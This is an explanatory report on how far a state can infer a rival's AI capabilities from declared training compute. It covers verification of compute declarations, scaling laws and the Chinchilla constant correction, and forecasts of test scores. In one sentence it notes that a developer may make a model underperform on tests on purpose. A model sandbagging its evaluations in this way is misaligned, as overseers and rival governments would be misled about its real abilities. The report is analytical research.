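# Predicting a rival's AI capabilities from declared training compute

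## How compute is meant to stand in for access to a rival's model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold every year since 2010. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Compute also leaves physical traces, such as chips, buildings and electricity bills, so an outsider can estimate it, or check someone else's figure, without access to the model. For these reasons, proposals for international agreements on AI often use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, which is the real concern.

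Suppose State A wants to know whether State B's newest model could find and exploit flaws in the software that runs A's power grid. The straightforward way to find out is to test the model, but B refuses. It may have a legitimate reason, since a tester with enough access to draw out the model's full abilities may also learn how B built it, or steal it. B may instead agree to declare how much compute it used for training and let A check parts of the declaration. A then has to infer what the model can do from the declared amount of compute.

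The United States and China are the obvious pair. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two might arrange to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Mutual testing is even further off. According to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, neither country's current rules give independent evaluators standing access to a model during training. If domestic inspectors lack that access, a foreign government is unlikely to get it.

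People who design AI agreements are fairly open about compute being second best. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an ideal agreement would restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps through international approval of a developer's argument that its system is safe. The field understands AI safety too poorly for that, so the paper works with limits on compute instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development, calls compute thresholds "a pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk".

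### What the number counts

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, the developer's software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the parameters to make it slightly less wrong. The unit of text is the token, a short chunk that is typically a word or part of one. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP count is a total, whereas FLOP per second is the speed of a chip or data centre. Some documents write the speed as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

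The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training follows, and consists of further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and it takes a lot when the model works through many intermediate steps before answering.

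For pre-training there is a simple rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller costs, such as comparing tokens with one another across a long text, but it is accurate enough for arguments about factors of two or more.

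Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just short of the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only some of their parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token has the same N as the hypothetical model, and the same compute if both are trained on the same number of tokens.

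A cannot use the formula to work out the number of parameters and tokens from compute alone. A 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run could mean 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler point out that compute does imply the parameter count if the developer divided it between parameters and data in the optimal ratio. But developers sometimes depart from that ratio on purpose, for example to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

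An outsider is more likely to be able to calculate C another way, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, the hypothetical run takes about 4,800 A100s ten weeks. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, and at 40 percent of it the same run needs roughly 12,000 chips to finish in the same time. So an inspector who can count the chips but has to guess how fast they ran may already be off by a factor of two in estimating compute, before trying to infer capability from it.

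It also matters which phases of training the declaration covers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research on how performance grows with compute concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a finished base model) usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute, with 14 percent the highest figure they knew of for a large model. Regulators would also have to repeat the measurement for every fine-tuned version. Their position was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker now that, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. A state assessing a rival would want the total, so in this report "training compute" covers both pre-training and post-training unless a figure is marked as pre-training only.

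### How much of a declaration a rival can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the checking into two jobs. A has to confirm that B used its declared compute as B claims, and that B has no undeclared large-scale compute use in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The approaches that depend on people could start with little preparation. Without substantial further research, a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. The paper lists as an open problem how to estimate the speed that a given cluster of chips should reach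 on a given job, which is the guess that made the inspector wrong by a factor of two.

Hidden chips look like the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the verification measures in eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become intractable as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. It cites counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

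According to the same paper, satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the hypothetical run in about 26 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that Bengio and colleagues think the largest runs have now passed, would take the same site more than nine months. Concealment is therefore a much bigger problem for mid-sized models than for the largest ones, though a state with several hidden sites could finish a large run sooner.

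### From a compute figure to a dangerous ability

Suppose the checks work and A believes the number. Getting from there to the power grid takes four inferences:

1. From declared compute to effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how efficient B's training methods are.
2. From effective compute to loss (the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text; lower is better) or to some other gauge of general ability.
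3. From general ability to scores on particular tests.
4. From test scores to a specific dangerous or military ability, such as breaking into a defended network.

Each link adds error, and the errors differ in kind.

Efficiency is the hardest adjustment for A to make, because it depends on how good B's methods are, and B has every reason to keep them secret. Effective compute is the amount of compute that a reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that methods improve enough each year to cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six. If B is a year ahead of where A thinks it is, its 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP are equivalent to between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods A assumes. If B is a year behind, they are equivalent to between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 4.5 × 10²⁴. The same honest declaration is therefore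 compatible with figures that differ by a factor of 36. The problem also arises within a single company. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 beats the older model on a range of tests. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, because nobody has agreed how to measure it and outsiders lack the access they would need.

The relationship between effective compute and loss is more regular. Researchers have fitted formulas to it, called scaling laws, though patterns in past data may not continue. The fitted curves flatten, so each further increase in compute reduces loss by less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the returns to raw compute shrink so much that even a company able to scale its models exponentially faster than others would eventually have little advantage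 in capability. If they are right, A could know B's compute exactly, see a tenfold gap, and still badly overestimate the difference in capability. However, they assume that models are trained to predict the next token from a fixed distribution of data, which is not true of reinforcement learning.

Test scores follow general ability only loosely. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in some of these cases even larger models did better again. On other tasks, scores jump suddenly as models get larger. Scoring can cause part of the jump, because if a test gives credit only for exactly right answers, the score stays flat while a model's answers get closer to correct. Scores also depend on how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe models whose ability to add large numbers rose sharply once users prompted them to work step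 by step. They also warn that a model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score without making it more capable.

Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, an AI agent produced working code that still needed a lot of human effort before a real project could use it. Predictions from declared compute can also understate what a rival can do, because a state may not need a strong general model for its purpose. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the structure of proteins, generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, and depend much more on the quality of the data. Declared compute for B's flagship model is no evidence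 either way about such a tool.

A could skip most of this by relying on test scores that B publishes, but only if it trusts B's choice of tests. Heim and Koessler warn that developers can choose evaluations that suit them or make a model underperform on purpose.

Errors accumulate quickly over the four steps. In a hypothetical case, if each step had a correlation of 0.9, which would be very good for this field, and the errors were independent, the correlation between declared compute and the dangerous ability would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Differences in compute would then account for only 43 percent of the variation in the ability. Heim and Koessler use a slightly different chain, from compute to loss to capabilities to risk, and reach a similar judgement without numbers. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations is perfect.

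### Filter and predictor

Heim and Koessler still defend compute thresholds. Their position is consistent because a government can use a compute figure in two different ways. It can use the figure as a filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, or as a predictor, to estimate what a particular model can do.

A crude filter can still be useful if it puts most of the worrying models above the threshold, since a harmless model caught by mistake only undergoes some unnecessary testing. Heim and Koessler think compute is the best metric currently available for such a filter. It tracks capability and risk to some extent, it is cheap to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. It rises with the cost of training, so small firms mostly escape the burden. It is also hard to cheat, because a developer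 who cuts compute without changing methods gets a weaker model. That is less reassuring between rivals, because a rival does not know whether the developer's methods have stayed the same. Heim and Koessler also respond to Hooker, who questions compute as a proxy for risk and thinks thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

They do not accept compute as the basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs, beyond a few precautions that the developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. They think requirements based on a cruder metric should be lighter and less final. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify models for scrutiny. Capability thresholds, which rest on tests of the model itself, should be the main trigger for additional safety measures. Thresholds for risk, meaning the likelihood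 and severity of harm, would be ideal, but estimates of risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions. The paper argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions because it is such an imperfect proxy. The decisions it discusses are a company's, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, but a government deciding whether to match a rival's build-up faces stakes at least as high.

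Both papers assume that someone will test the models the compute filter catches. A can't test B's models, because B refuses to allow it, which is why A is looking at compute. A can still use the filter to decide which of B's projects its intelligence agencies should focus on, or which ones to raise in talks. But if A wants to know whether a model threatens the power grid, it has to use compute as a predictor, and no later test will correct the prediction.

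Compute still has some value to A, because testing has serious problems too. Heim and Koessler point out that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, that outsiders have difficulty verifying the results, and that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Compute may well be the best evidence A will get. How far to rely on it depends on how much models with the same compute differ in what they can do. The cleanest evidence on that comes from experiments in which researchers vary the compute and hold the training method fixed.

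## Training experiments on how loss falls with compute

A scaling experiment uses many small models to predict how a larger one will perform. A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers use these experiments to decide beforehand how big the model should be and how much text to train it on. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the work into four stages. First, researchers choose a recipe, meaning an architecture, a mixture of data, and settings such as the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters). Second, they train models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Third, they measure each model's loss, usually on text kept out of training. Finally, they fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they care about.

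A model's loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss reported here is the average over all tokens. A loss of 1.92 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15 percent.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11 percent when the model size suited the compute budget. Many details of the design had little effect. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. This is encouraging for State A, which cannot see such design choices in State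 B's models.

Their advice on how to spend compute was later abandoned. They recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about five times larger and not quite double the data. GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models of the period, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

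Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each to find the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

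Hoffmann's team tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, almost 200 times the largest of those nine budgets. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. The prediction worked, although the team had only those two runs at large scale and none between them and the nine smaller budgets.

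Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier experiment's error to its learning-rate schedule, which was designed for one fixed length of training. Loss measured partway through such a run is higher than in a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite later work that attributes the error to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a warm-up period of constant length. They estimate that moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over much of the range in current use.

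### The loss formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants fitted to the runs were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. A and B here do not refer to the two states.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and ten times as many parameters divide it by about 2.2. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, and ten times as many tokens divide it by about 1.9. As both penalties shrink, E makes up a larger share of the total, which is why the curve flattens.

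Compute enters through the rule C = 6ND. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens come to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the predicted loss is:

L = 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92

Now take a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens (12.25 trillion, to make the compute equal):

L = 1.69 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 1.95

The model is almost nine times smaller, but its predicted loss is only 1.4 percent higher. For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. So with the right constants, State A could predict the loss closely even if it were badly wrong about how State B divided its compute.

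However, because the curve is so flat, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. With the same constants, a run with the best possible split would reach a loss of 1.95 using about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. In that sense, the 8-billion-parameter run wastes more than half its compute.

Developers accept this waste to get a model that is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A state that wants to run very many copies may well prefer the smaller model.

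The example also extrapolates the formula. It has about 1,500 tokens per parameter, whereas the controlled runs in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) stop at 160. The true penalty for training a small model for that long could be larger or smaller than 0.03.

### An error in the published constants

Two years later, a group at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they read it off a chart. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and got quite different constants:

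L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They identified two causes. The paper had rounded its constants, printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at a typical 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The early stop also explains why the original paper gave such a narrow range for one of its results. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

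The formula gives these losses for three runs of about the same size, using the unrounded original constants and the corrected ones:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical small model | 8 billion | 12.25 trillion | 1.95 | 2.02 |

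The two sets of constants give different answers about whether the small model beats Gopher and how much extra compute it takes to train past the optimum. With the corrected constants, the best split of compute between model size and data would match the small model using about a fifth of its compute, compared with a little under half with the original constants. The differences in loss are large enough to matter. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.03 to 0.05 in the table, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

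The original and corrected constants come from the same formula and the same training runs, but their predictions diverge as compute increases. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model under the original constants has 420 billion parameters, 39 trillion training tokens and a predicted loss of 1.79, compared with 1 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.88 under the corrected ones. If State A believed the original constants, it would expect State B to reach 1.88 with 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50 times less compute. Under the corrected constants, no amount of compute would reach 1.79, because it is below E, the lowest possible loss (though E has a standard error of 0.03, so it could be lower).

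Chinchilla's practical advice proved more reliable than its constants. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, while the original constants implied about 70. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the recommended ratio fairly robust to the discrepancies. However, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

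### Equally good fits that disagree

Even without software errors, extrapolating from these experiments would be difficult, because a curve with a low floor and a slow decline can look almost the same, over the range that researchers have tested, as one with a higher floor and a faster decline. The two curves separate only beyond that range. The original and corrected Chinchilla constants differ in this way.

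To measure how much predictions from well-fitting curves can differ, Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the predicted compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard method's fitting errors were between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. But better optimisation may not be enough. In an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

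These factors correspond to much smaller errors in loss. In the 10²⁶ example above, a factor of 50 in compute corresponded to a difference of 0.09 in loss, or about 5 percent. State A is predicting loss from compute, so the smaller error is the relevant one. Whether 5 percent is accurate enough depends on how test scores change with loss.

Two other recent papers help explain where the errors come from. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how measurement errors affect a straight line fitted to logarithms. An error in the middle of the tested range shifts the whole line slightly, while an error at either end tilts it, and the effect of the tilt grows the further the line is extended. The largest run, which sits at one end, is the most expensive to repeat. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that in nearly all cases the fitted constants were sensitive to the range of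 runs included.

The choice of formula also matters, especially when there are few runs to fit. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative that links the size and data terms instead of simply adding them. On a full grid of runs from one published collection, it hardly improved the most distant extrapolations, with an error of 2.3 against 2.5 for Chinchilla's formula. On a smaller, L-shaped selection from the same collection, its error was 1.6 against 9.8 for Chinchilla's.

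*ScAn-Bench* (2026) is more favorable to the Chinchilla formula, which consistently extrapolated loss better than a plain power law. But it warns that the formula can fit the losses well without recovering the true constants, so a model size calculated from the fitted constants is unreliable. State A can tolerate this weakness because it cares more about the loss of State B's model than about the model's size.

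### What an outsider lacks

The developers discussed so far have their own training runs to fit, but State A has only a compute figure for State B and, at best, some experiments of its own. It can still reasonably expect State B's loss to follow a curve of the same general shape. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on the kind of text they had trained on, and the gaps between the losses stayed roughly constant as the losses fell.

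The constants in the scaling law depend on how a model is built and trained. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes extrapolation from pilot runs within a single model family, and notes that changing the data or the training procedure can change the curve itself. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Architecture can change how steeply loss falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the slope, which suggests that State A's curve would run roughly parallel to State B's unless State B had found a fundamentally different design.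 But the models tested had at most 29 million parameters, and parallel curves can still be far apart if one developer's methods are more efficient.

It would not necessarily help if State B declared its loss too, because loss is an average per token and developers cut text into tokens differently. In the data used by Kaplan and colleagues, a token covered 4.3 characters on average. Suppose State A's model has a loss of 1.92 with tokens of that length, and State B's tokens are 10 percent longer. A model from State B that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of 2.11, because each token contains more to predict. This difference comes only from token length, and it is more than twice the gap between the two sets of Chinchilla constants at 10²⁶ FLOP.

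Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues did so when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher. Both models must still process the same text. If State B measures loss on its own data, and that data contains a lot of repetitive computer code, the loss will be lower than it would be on novels or news.

State A could train a series of small models, fit a curve of loss against compute, and extrapolate to State B's declared compute. This would estimate what State A could achieve with that much compute. To estimate what State B could achieve, State A would need the constants for State B's curve, and State B could not prove those without disclosing a good deal about the training runs behind them.

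## Training experiments on how test scores follow from compute

Even if State A could predict the loss of State B's model to within a few percent, it would still need to know what a model with that loss can do. Test scores can jump even while loss falls smoothly.

### From probability to a right answer

Multiple-choice tests show why most clearly, because their scores come from the same kind of probabilities that make up the loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation through twelve such tests and five families of openly released models. The grading software works as follows:

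1. It looks up the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer, out of everything the model could write after the question. This probability also gives the model's loss on that answer.
2. It divides that probability by the combined probability of all the listed answers, which gives the right answer's share.
3. It marks the question right if the right answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

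In a hypothetical example, four models answer a question with four listed answers. The models differ only in compute, and each has ten times as much as the one before. Each tenfold increase multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 1.6. In the smallest model, one plausible wrong answer is twice as likely as the right one. The other two wrong answers each have a probability of 0.005 in all four models.

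| Compute | Probability of right answer | Loss on right answer | Probability of tempting answer | Right answer's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.020 | 25% | Wrong |
| 10× | 0.016 | 4.14 | 0.022 | 33% | Wrong |
| 100× | 0.025 | 3.69 | 0.024 | 42% | Right |
| 1,000× | 0.040 | 3.22 | 0.026 | 53% | Right |

The loss falls by nearly the same amount from each model to the next, but the test score changes only between the second and third models. Someone who saw only the first two scores would have no reason to expect an improvement.

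Knowing the loss on the right answer would also not be enough to predict the jump. If the tempting answer's probability grew faster, from 0.020 to 0.028, 0.036 and 0.044, all four models would get the question wrong, even with the same probabilities for the right answer as before. A model is guaranteed to get the question right only when the right answer's share is above half, so the largest model could get it wrong with a share of 43 percent although the third model in the table got it right with 42.

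Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to become more likely as compute grows, perhaps because larger models get better at recognising what an answer to the question could look like. But the relationship is loose, and among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each question to see how much each step weakens the link with compute. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the right answer. After the second step, only about 40 percent did, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other tests followed a similar pattern.

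A test score averages many questions, so it can rise smoothly even if the mark on each question jumps, as long as the jumps come at different levels of compute. However, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that the influence of the wrong answers does not average out. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the mark only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer, so the average probability of the wrong answers is not very informative. They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong answer to each question, but leave open whether this is feasible. State A would need to run State B's models to attempt it.

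### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. Emergent abilities would be the worst case for State A, because a curve fitted to small models would give no warning of them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes a dispute over how often these sudden jumps in scores come from the models rather than from the scoring method.

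The sceptical view of sudden jumps in test scores goes back to a 2023 paper in which Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that changing the metric can make a jump disappear. Suppose the right answer is 20 tokens long, the grader accepts only a perfect match, and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. At 70 percent per token, the model produces the whole answer less than once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent it succeeds about 1 percent of the time, at 90 percent about 12 percent, and at 95 percent about 36 percent. Scoring each token separately would show steady progress. Small tests make the problem worse, since 100 questions are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1 percent from zero.

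Other researchers think some of the jumps are real. Du and colleagues claimed in 2024 that scores become predictable only after loss falls below a certain threshold, and Lourie and colleagues cite more recent work in which some improvements stayed abrupt under other metrics. Better metrics also have limits. The Brier score gives partial credit according to the probability of every listed answer, so it does not jump when one answer overtakes another. But in later work, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that it did not restore the correlation with compute lost in the second step.

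The dispute matters less to State A than it might seem, because an attack on the power grid either succeeds or fails, and a nearly correct exploit may be worth nothing. Successful attacks can therefore appear suddenly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly.

A smoother measure helps forecasters who can run it on smaller models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that gives models varying amounts of help with each problem, so that even weak ones score above zero. Using models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the method forecast the score of a 10²³ FLOP model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Forecasters could therefore predict the ability from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only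 if they had access to those models and a way to give them hints.

### Predicting scores through loss or directly from compute

Most forecasts of test scores use two stages. The forecaster fits one curve that gives loss for a given amount of compute and another that gives the score for a given loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) states the usual second curve as:

score = a · σ(b · (L − l₀)) + c

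L is the loss, usually measured on the test's own answers. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The constant c is the score at the bottom of the S, a is the height of the S, l₀ is the loss halfway up, and b sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. Each combination of model and test requires a new fit of all four constants.

Predicting loss from compute, and then test scores from loss, may account for differences in how a developer spent its compute. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes, or with different amounts of training text, had similar scores if they had the same loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, scores on every test followed a single curve against loss, whether the developers had repeated their training text or paraphrased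 it. This would help State A, which may not know how State B divided its compute. But these runs shared one setup, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tests.

The alternative is to skip loss and fit the score to compute directly. Krajewski and colleagues, a group at Apple, tried this in December 2025 with 130 training runs and twelve popular tests of general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Their largest model had 17 billion parameters, and their longest run used about 350 billion tokens. They used this formula:

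−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score as a fraction of the maximum, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.2, for example, three successive tenfold increases in compute would raise a model's score from 30 percent to 47, 62 and then 74 percent.

A formula with constants fitted to training runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 points, or 4.7 percent of the true score. The error was 0.5 points on one set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

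Krajewski and colleagues at Apple also fitted two versions of the two-stage method to their own runs. These had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the difference to errors in predicted loss, which the second stage amplifies. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison relies on one group's implementation of a rival method. The reported averages also match those for only five of the twelve tests, all multiple-choice, so the comparison probably doesn't cover maths or code.

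The direct formula depends on conditions that a compute figure does not reveal. All the runs behind it had 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for minimising loss. For other ratios, the Apple group replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in the formula for loss:

−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

This version had an average error of 1.8 points when tested on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, or with 160 tokens per parameter. To use it, State A would need to know the number of parameters in State B's model and the number of training tokens, as well as the compute.

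The training data can matter even more. The Apple group's main mixture was 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent maths. When the group repeated the experiment with only ordinary web text, using up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the models did no better than chance on the code and maths tests, though scores on eight other tests still followed the formula. So two models with the same compute, design and tokens per parameter can differ in whether they can program, and programming is close to the ability State A is worried about.

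### How far ahead the forecasts hold

A forecast across a factor of 6.7 in compute covers only about 16 months of growth if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year. The Apple group's largest run was also about 2,500 times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether forecasts work over much longer distances when the model has to write out its own solution, as it would when writing software. They used Pythia, a family of eight openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, along with checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

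The researchers then ran a back-test, using models trained with less compute to predict the GSM8K results of the largest Pythia model, which was trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. They repeatedly lowered the compute limit for the models in the fit to find where the forecasts became unreliable. Forecasts of success on a single attempt at each problem, or at least once in a hundred attempts, were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute. For at least one success in ten thousand attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude.

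Even within that distance, the forecasts were less precise than their error of around 10 percent suggests, because the error levelled off at 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the success rate, not of the rate itself. If the true rate were 50 percent, a forecast with that error would fall between about 47 and 54 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, the forecast would fall between about 1.4 and 3.0 percent. The method is therefore least precise, in relative terms, for abilities that a model is only beginning to acquire.

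The same researchers tried replacing compute with the probability each model gave to a correct written solution. The fitted constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before. State A could not use this measure because calculating it requires running the model.

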